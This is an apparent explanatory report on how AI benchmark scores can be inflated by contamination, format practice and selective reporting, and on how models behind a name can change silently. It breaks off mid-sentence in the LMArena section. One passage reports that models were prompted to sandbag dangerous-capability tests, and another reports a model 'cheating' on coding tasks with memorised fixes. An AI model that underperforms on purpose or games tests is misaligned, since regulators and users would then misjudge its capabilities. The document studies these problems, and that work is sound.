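# Benchmark gaming and silent model degradation: do reported AI scores track general performance over time?

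## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The tasks may be school math problems, chemistry exam questions, or bugs in real software that the model has to fix. Developers announce each new model with its scores on a selection of benchmarks, and the public takes rising scores to mean that models are becoming more capable.

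A benchmark score can misrepresent a model's general performance, meaning how well the model does across the tasks people use it for, including tasks that no benchmark contains. The score can rise because the model or its developer has adapted to the test, without a matching improvement in general performance. A model in use can also get worse while its name and published scores stay the same.

### From question to score

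*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranked the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 model announcements. GPQA-Diamond ranked second. It is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology that are meant to be too hard for non-experts, even with a search engine.

To score a model on GPQA-Diamond, an evaluator first writes a prompt containing the question, four possible answers and an instruction about how to reply. Software sends the prompt to the model along with settings such as the temperature (how randomly the model picks words) and the reasoning effort (how much the model works through the problem before it answers). A grader, which can be a program, a person or a second model, then checks whether the answer is correct. Here it is typically a short program that looks for a letter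 from A to D. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

The harness, or scaffold, is the software that supplies the prompts, tools and limits. It matters little when the model only has to choose a multiple-choice answer, but a great deal in a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The model works through many steps with the tools the harness provides, and the grader runs the finished code against a suite of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching the harness alone changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

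Even in the simple case, a benchmark score depends on the harness, the settings, the host and the day of the test, as well as the model. Four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond all word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Several companies host copies of openly released models, and in Epoch AI's test some of these hosts cut replies short or returned error messages, which counted as wrong answers. One host did not receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

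### What goes into the number

The questions in a benchmark, such as a set of 198 science questions, stand in for a capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, no one can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. Anyone who concludes from a high GSM8K score that a model is good at reasoning assumes that the problems test reasoning and that exact matching is a sound way to score the answers. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their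 benchmark measures what it should. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

A benchmark score can reflect a model's ability on the intended kind of task, but also its prior exposure to the questions, its fit to the test's format, the harness and settings used to run the test, errors in the test, and chance. Of these, only ability should carry over to new work.

The most direct distortion is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 studies critical of benchmarks, describes a 2023 test of GPT-4 on programming-contest problems. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the contest site before 5 September 2021, but none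 of those added later. The obvious safeguard is a held-out test, whose questions the developer has not seen and could not have trained on.

A score can also depend on the format of the answers. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format, so a model can know the answer and still lose the point, and practice with the format alone can raise its score. Questions also reflect the source they were taken from. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often cite, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and success on them does not predict success with large numbers. In an older medical case that Eriksson and colleagues report, an image classifier detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the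 condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

Errors in the test usually lower scores. The research organisation FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and found that published evidence directly contradicted the official answer in about 29% of them. A model loses the point if it answers such a question correctly but gains it if it has memorised the official answer, so a score above what a correct test-taker could reach is a warning sign. Coding benchmarks have a similar fault when their tests reject correct fixes.

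The harness is a partial exception to the rule that only a model's ability carries over from the benchmark to customers' own use. Customers keep the harness's benefit if they use the same harness and reasoning effort as the evaluator, but not if they use a plainer product or lower reasoning effort.

A benchmark score doesn't separate ability from the other factors that contribute to it. A score of 80% may come entirely from ability, or 70 points may come from ability and 10 from memorization. The only way to tell is to change one factor while holding the others constant.

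### How much of a score is chance

Chance is the one component with a simple formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, the typical size of this chance error, the standard error, is

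$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. A model that gets 80% on 500 independent questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

Now suppose a competitor gets 81% on a test of the same size. Both scores have error, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.5 points. The one-point lead is less than half of that, so it is very weak evidence that the competitor is better.

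The comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions, because the same ones tend to be hard for both. Miller recommends taking the difference question by question. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops from 2.5 points to about 1.8, though a one-point lead could still easily be due to chance. A reader with only two published averages cannot do this calculation, since it needs both models' results on each question.

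The error is larger than the formula suggests when questions are not independent, as when a benchmark asks several questions about one passage or translates one question into many languages. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The formula can also understate the error on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind these intervals, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198, so its standard error may exceed the 2.8 points that the formula gives at a score of 80%.

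Evaluators can reduce the error by asking each question several times. This averages out variation in the model's answers to the same question, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions the test happens to contain. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited repetition removes just two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

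A score with a small standard error can still be distorted in the other ways. For example, a score based on ten thousand contaminated questions is very precise but does not measure the intended ability.

### Why scores become targets

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares AI benchmarks with human exams, whose designers have long worried about coaching, teaching to the test and advance knowledge of the questions.

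A benchmark score changes mainly with the model's ability as long as nobody is trying to raise the score. A developer who wants a higher score can also get one by giving the model practice on the test's format or by using a better harness, and either may take less work than building a more able model.

Developers have good reason to aim for high benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues write that companies use benchmark results to attract customers and investors, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. A test can remain useful for publicity even after it loses credibility. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse published its criticism of the test.

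Benchmark gaming is any choice by a developer that raises a published score more than it raises general performance. This definition is based on effects because outsiders seldom know developers' motives, which vary a good deal. A developer who deliberately trains on the test questions is cheating. Careless contamination is more common and makes the score just as wrong. It happens when people copy benchmark questions onto web pages and a developer collects web pages by the billion for training without filtering the questions out.

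A score can also mislead when a model has really improved, but only at a narrow skill. If a developer trains a model hard on mathematics and it gets better, even at problems nobody has published, the mathematics score is accurate. It becomes misleading only when someone presents the gain as general improvement. This kind of training can overlap with gaming. A developer who picks mathematics because announcements feature it will raise published scores faster than general performance, which meets the definition of gaming even though the skill is real. New questions help distinguish narrow improvement from contamination. A contaminated model does worse on new problems of the same kind, while a narrowly improved model does about as well on them but worse on other work than its score suggests.

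Outright misreporting of scores seems uncommon. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers published for leading models of 2023 to 2025 with the results of its own runs, and most agreed closely. This agreement is not evidence against contamination, because a model trained on the questions will score well no matter who runs the test.

### Two comparisons over time

People who ask whether AI scores can be trusted over time may be comparing one model release with the next, or comparing what is offered under the same model name at different dates.

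When two model releases are compared on the same benchmark, errors that affect both equally cancel out. A wrong answer key, for example, lowers both scores by about the same amount, so the difference between them stays about the same. The comparison can mislead when other influences on the scores change between releases. Exposure to the test questions tends to increase, because public questions spread across the web and the newer model usually has newer training data. Test harnesses also improve, and default settings change. Often the releases have no test in common. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected from 2025 announcements, 38.5% appeared in only one release. Comparison then requires linking, which uses shared questions or shared models to put scores from different tests or test versions on one scale.

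Scores reported under the same model name at different times may come from different models. Some names refer to snapshots, which are versions that are supposed not to change. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a different version at any time. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives an example of each: claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that model. A missing date no longer reliably indicates an alias, because Anthropic's undated names are also fixed snapshots from the 4.6 generation on. Google moves its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI's *Changelog* lists three updates to the model behind the name chat-latest between June and October 2026.

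A silent change is an unannounced change in what a model name delivers, and degradation is a change that makes a model worse at tasks its users care about. Both can happen without a new model. Anthropic keeps the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, constant for each snapshot, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and other machinery around the model can change and occasionally alter its behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-handling bug that had degraded the performance of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier. OpenAI rightly advised customers who work with images to run their evaluations again, because any image score from before the fix measured a version of the product that no longer existed.

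Safety decisions rely on both comparisons. Eriksson and colleagues explain that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models are classed as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act and so face extra duties. An inflated score can trigger those duties needlessly, or persuade a hospital to trust a model with work it cannot do. A score that is too low is more dangerous. A developer who wants to escape regulation has a motive to make a model underperform, which is called sandbagging. Researchers have shown that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus can be prompted to fail tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. Even an accurate assessment covers only the model version and surrounding software that were tested. If the provider later points the alias to a different version or replaces a safety classifier, the public gets an unassessed system under the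 same name.

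## Training on benchmark data

Developers train a language model first on trillions of words of text, much of it from the web, and then, in a stage called fine-tuning, on smaller sets of worked examples and graded exercises. Benchmark questions can get into the training data at either stage without the developer noticing. Anyone with access to that data can often find the questions, but measuring how much they raised a score is harder.

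### How test questions enter training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways that benchmark questions, or ones like them, get into training data. Benchmark makers publish their questions on public sites, where web crawlers pick them up. Bloggers and teachers repost questions with worked solutions. Fine-tuning datasets contain question-and-answer pairs that resemble a benchmark's. A developer can also deliberately add the questions to get a better score.

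Some benchmark makers also build their tests from material that was already public. MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic checked the training data of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, and found a large fraction of the MMMU-Pro images in it, mostly from textbooks and homework-help sites.

A model can also learn the solution to a test problem from a paraphrase, a translation or a version with different names. *Soft contamination* calls these semantic duplicates and looks for them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish what they trained it on. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the Olmo 3 data contains a function that does this by another method. Probably nobody copied it from the benchmark, since programmers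 often write such functions. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces. They searched all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true share for Codeforces is probably higher. A language model judged which matches were real duplicates, and the researchers checked 190 of its judgments by hand.

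Benchmark material can also enter training through synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. A developer who shows a model some benchmark questions and asks for thousands more like them gets questions that closely resemble the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews earlier work, notes that datasets derived from benchmarks can contaminate a model even when no string of text matches. Developers now also rephrase existing text in bulk to get more training material, so the Olmo 3 researchers expect closed models to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3 does. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

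Test questions also still end up in training data by accident. The Olmo team made a serious effort to filter them out, but one of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning datasets contained exact copies of 70% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the team reported a score.

### Searching the training data

The usual check is a search for strings of text that appear in both the training data and a benchmark. Anthropic describes its version in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published on the model's testing. For multiple-choice tests, Anthropic removed every document that contained five or more exact question-answer pairs. For longer questions, it used 20-grams, runs of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), and removed any document with more than a 40% overlap in 20-grams with a benchmark.

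A little rewording gets a copied question past such a filter. A 100-token question contains 81 overlapping runs of 20 tokens. Changing one token in the middle breaks 20 of those runs, so three well-spaced changes leave only 21 (26%) intact, too few for the filter to flag the copy.

Searching by meaning catches more duplicates than searching by wording. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then looks for close pairs. Many close pairs only share a subject. For MBPP, only 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches in the Olmo 3 data were real duplicates, so a person or a model has to judge each candidate. This kind of search is practical for small training sets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions, about five million pairs,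 by exact wording, near-duplicate wording and meaning. By contrast, embedding the Olmo 3 sample, which contained the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining text, took eight specialised processors two days.

Benchmark makers can help keep test questions out of training data by putting a canary string in their files. This is a distinctive sequence of characters that marks a document for developers to exclude. Anthropic drops documents that contain one. The method depends on developers' cooperation, and it misses copies of the questions that omit the string. A canary can also help detect contamination, because a model that can recite it must have been trained on text containing it. However, that text may have been a discussion of canaries with no test questions.

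The Opus 4.5 card describes a case in which all these filters failed. On one problem from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the model calculated a probability of 27,903/32,768 and had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the official answer, although nothing in its written working led there. It had mistakenly subtracted one. The correct fraction is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128 and gives 237. Anthropic then searched again and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data.

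### Looking for traces in the model

Any user can look for traces of the training data in a model's output. The simplest method is to give the model the first half of a question and check whether it writes the second half word for word. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the frontier models tested (the most capable of their time) could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems. Reproducing such text is strong evidence that the model was exposed to it, but failing to do so is only weak evidence against exposure, because a model can learn from a question that it cannot recite, and a provider can train a model to avoid reciting.

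Another test uses the order of the questions. If a benchmark's questions are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other. An evaluator therefore feeds the model the whole list in the published order, records the probability it gives to the text, and repeats this with shuffled lists. With *m* shuffles, of which *k* come out at least as probable as the published order, the chance of so extreme a result without contamination is

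$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01. This method limits false alarms without assuming anything about how hard the questions are. But it requires the model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, which providers of closed models seldom offer. It also misses a model that was trained on the questions one by one, in scrambled order or in paraphrase. And if the benchmark's makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, even a model that was not trained on them will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffle.

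### Comparing old questions with new ones

The remaining methods need only scores. One is to alter the questions so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. Anthropic did this with CharXiv Reasoning, a test on charts from scientific papers, after confirming that most of the test's question-answer pairs were in its training data. For 100 questions, staff changed either the image or what the question asked, for example from the second-highest line in a chart to the second-lowest. Claude Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so having the answers in the training data apparently did little to raise Mythos Preview's score. However, the altered questions may have been slightly easier, which would hide some memorisation, and a score on 100 questions has a standard error of three or four points.

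Altering a test question always leaves some doubt about whether its difficulty changed too. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about OpenAI's September 2026 model, reports that the model's score on a security benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The drop could be mostly due to the model having memorized the original tasks, or the new tasks could be harder.

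A model cannot have memorised questions written after its training data was collected, which is how the contest problems described earlier revealed GPT-4's memorisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses such questions to test mathematics. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Anthropic had collected almost all of the training data, and Mythos 5 scored 99.8% at most of its effort settings. For ArXivMath, which takes questions from recent research papers, Anthropic used only questions from March and April 2026.

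Dated questions soon become less useful because newer models have later knowledge cutoffs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the March and April questions no longer offer the same protection for the successor. A new set of questions can also differ in difficulty from the last, and a contest problem with a new date may reuse an old idea. The most careful alternative is to write a new test that matches the old one, and the standard example is GSM1k.

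### GSM1k, a new test to match an old one

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, came out in 2021, and by 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of this performance came from memorization. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote one that took about as many steps to solve. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final cut that made the answers similar in size to those in GSM8K.

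A lower score on the new test is a sign of overfitting only if the new test is no harder, so the team checked that too. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Others had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and solved an average of 4.07 old ones or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both tests.

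The worst models dropped by about 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size and release, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems.

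The pattern across a model family is stronger evidence than any single figure. At a score of 80%, a test of 1,205 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between scores on two tests of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A two-point drop in one model could therefore be chance, but chance is much less likely to explain the same drop in nearly every model from one company.

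To see whether memorisation was the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K itself. For a problem made up of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and *c* characters long, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

which is the log of the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it, added up and divided by length. Models that found the text more probable tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was 0.36, with a *p*-value of 0.03 (the abstract labels the same number *r*²). That is a modest relationship, and the exceptions are informative. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability, and their makers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet these models hardly dropped at all. Zhang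 and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are only part of the story. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles the benchmark, or picked the version of the model that scored best on it.

Overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems than on the benchmark, but it solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

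The leading models' scores may have dropped only slightly because their developers filtered benchmark problems out of the training data more thoroughly, or because the models were good enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for just that one. Training on thousands of grade-school word problems could also have made the leading models better at that narrow kind of task, which would raise their scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

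### Practice on the same kind of task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about the test during training, even if no test question leaks. Qwen's developers, for example, put instruction-and-answer data into pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

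The study took 56 base models (models before fine-tuning) and divided them at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. It then fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is the model's accuracy on a benchmark and *C* is the compute used in pretraining. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing, *r*, until log *C* passes the point $c_e$, and then rises linearly with log *C*, with slope α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the advantage of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same compute.

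The newer models' advantage (θ) was 7 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each test. Older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while newer ones improved little, as would be expected if they had already trained on similar material.

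Contamination would not produce this result so neatly, and a further experiment makes it a less likely cause. In the standard versions of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage on these versions. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, newer models had an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. Since only the format had changed, newer models had evidently become better at that format.

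Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not call this malpractice. Equal practice can close a real gap as well as a spurious one, so the finding does not show that the newer models' advantage was spurious. If a newer model has properly learned to solve word problems and an older one learns it from 600,000 examples, their scores will meet, but the newer model would still have served customers better before the older one had that training. This defence is weak for multiple-choice questions, since few customers need a model that picks lettered options. The same method of training can therefore be gaming on MMLU, by the definition used here, and much less so on GSM8K. The researchers propose giving all models the same practice before comparing them, which works for models with downloadable weights but is mostly not possible for closed ones.

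### How much contamination adds to a score

Researchers can isolate the effect of contamination best when they contaminate a model themselves. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. After fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. After fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Its score rose from 21.7% to 40% on one competition, the 2025 AIME, but stayed at 77.5% on another, the 2023 AMC. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave an average of 61.2%, so the contaminated model made more than half of that gain over the 42.5% baseline with about 1% as much data.

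Few serious developers would train on three copies of a test. *Soft contamination* tested a milder case using MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. The researchers took half its questions, wrote four reworded versions of each, and swapped these 500 texts into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 ordinary examples. They then compared the resulting model with the same model fine-tuned only on clean data.

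| Model | Gain on questions with reworded copies in training | Gain on the other half of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The gains on the other half make contamination hard to detect. An evaluator who kept some of a benchmark's questions secret and compared scores on the secret and public questions would see a gap of only a few points, and might conclude that contamination had barely affected the score. Finding the problem requires a different test of the same ability. On TrueDetective, a separate set of mystery stories, contaminated Olmo 3 did no better than before, and Qwen3 improved modestly.

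These figures show the effect contamination can have at one level of exposure, and that level is debatable. The researchers based it on the rate of duplicates they had found for MBPP, whose exercises are so elementary that any large collection of code will contain them. They found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data. Results also differed on other benchmarks. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one combination of changes made the model worse. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the model's score on a separate coding test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like real learning.

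For released models the evidence is thinner. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), an audit of several models, found that suspicious gains were widespread but very uneven, so two models with similar scores may deserve different degrees of trust, and no standard discount will correct for that. Endor Labs, which sells security software, reports in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype* that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 tasks in the company's test of secure coding, almost always by using fixes remembered from training. It says no instruction in the prompt can prevent this.

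### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A test maker can try to prevent all of this by keeping the questions private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a seemingly private collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, the model with which it set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role and obtained it shortly before the o3 announcement. Only later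 did Epoch AI explain who owned the problems and who could see them.

Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems was a verbal agreement, in a statement posted under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. As described there, the agreement covers only training. A company could keep to it and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide what kind of mathematics to train it on. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way. No public evidence contradicts this denial, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

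Epoch AI's safeguard is a set of 50 problems whose statements OpenAI receives without the solutions. A model that had memorised solutions should do worse on these than on the other problems. The set was unfinished when Epoch AI published its clarification, so it could not have been used to check the o3 score when OpenAI announced it. With only 50 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so only a large effect would stand out. OpenAI can also read the statements and could in principle have experts solve them or write similar problems, so the set is not fully held out.

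### How developers treat suspect answers

Filtering happens before a model is finished. Anthropic's system cards also describe what the company does about answers that look suspect afterwards.

A model with web access can look up an answer during the test. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam with web search, it blocked pages known to discuss the test, and it lists them in an appendix to the June 2026 card. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a page. The September card also has a blocklist for this test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rerunning the flagged problems with a blocklist lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a set of notes on a post that Anthropic published in March 2026.

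The fullest account of memorised answers covers Claude Mythos Preview on three versions of SWE-bench. A Claude model compared each fix with the official one and estimated the probability that it came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any model's attempt looked suspicious and scored the models on the rest. At the reference setting, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original leads ranged from 9.5 to 24.4 points, so most of each lead remained.

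That is decent evidence that visible copying does not explain the improvement. It is weaker evidence against a model having learned from the official fix and then written its own version, because the comparison would not flag that. Anthropic also reports that, as the suspicious problems were added back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's held steady. This counts against Anthropic's own model, because the same pattern would appear if Mythos Preview had memorised some hard problems that the others could not solve.

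Anthropic left the MMMU-Pro score out of the card. It could not easily write variants of equal difficulty, so it could not estimate how the images in its training data affected the score.

### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders can more easily show that a model has seen a test than that it has not. An outsider who finds that a model has reproduced an official fix word for word has proof that it saw that problem. A company's claim in a system card that contamination was low rests on training data and transcripts the company has not released. The published blocklist is an exception, since anyone can read it and use it in their own runs.

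Contest dates are public, but outsiders have only the developer's word for the cutoff date of the training data. The best independent check is still to write new questions and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on the old ones. This costs money, and once the questions have been used, later models can't be assumed not to have seen them. To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k through the servers of the companies they were checking. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on it, but kept back a few problems in case they did.

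Outsiders can search the training data only of models like Olmo 3, whose developers have made it public. Olmo 3's contamination is documented because of this openness. The researchers who found the duplicates warn against concluding that it is any worse than models whose data outsiders can't search.

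## Selective reporting and tuning for public leaderboards

A developer can improve its published scores by choosing what to report, even if it never trains on test questions. It chooses the benchmarks, the settings, the number of attempts, the competing models in the table and which version of its own model to test, so the overall impression can be wrong even when every number is correct.

### What developers choose to show

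Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which one scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about ten. Each developer can then publish a table of only the benchmarks on which its own model scored higher.

Outsiders can study only the results that companies choose to publish. Baack and colleagues reviewed 139 model releases from 2025, 112 of which included at least one benchmark score. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Developers also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

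This does not prove that developers hide bad results. The study covers models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and these need different tests. Developers also have good reason to drop a benchmark once every model does well on it. The researchers looked only at announcements, and some of the missing scores may be in the longer technical documents. But a reader who compares two companies' announcements will often find few tests in common, and the companies chose which tests to include.

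Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 shows how much the choice of test can matter. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised that Scout, the smallest of the models, could take in 10 million tokens of text at once. Part of the evidence was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find a planted fact in a long text. Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* calls success on this test necessary but not sufficient for a good long-context model. A harder test from Fiction.live asks about the plots of long stories. Scout scored 15.6% on it at 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The text of Meta's announcement compares the Llama 4 models with several Gemini 2.0 models but does not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro.

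The number of attempts can change a score even more. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five tries 83% of the time. Both figures are legitimate if the developer labels them, and the second is useful to a customer who can check answers automatically. But comparing one company's five-try score with a rival's single-try score is misleading. Developers can also choose the test settings. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter cites a researcher who ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published.

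### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

A public leaderboard run by a third party removes some of these choices because it gives every model the same test. The best known is LMArena, which began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Baack and colleagues used it to help select the developers for their study. A visitor types any prompt, two models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

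A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports and games. It gives each model *i* a rating $R_i$ and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

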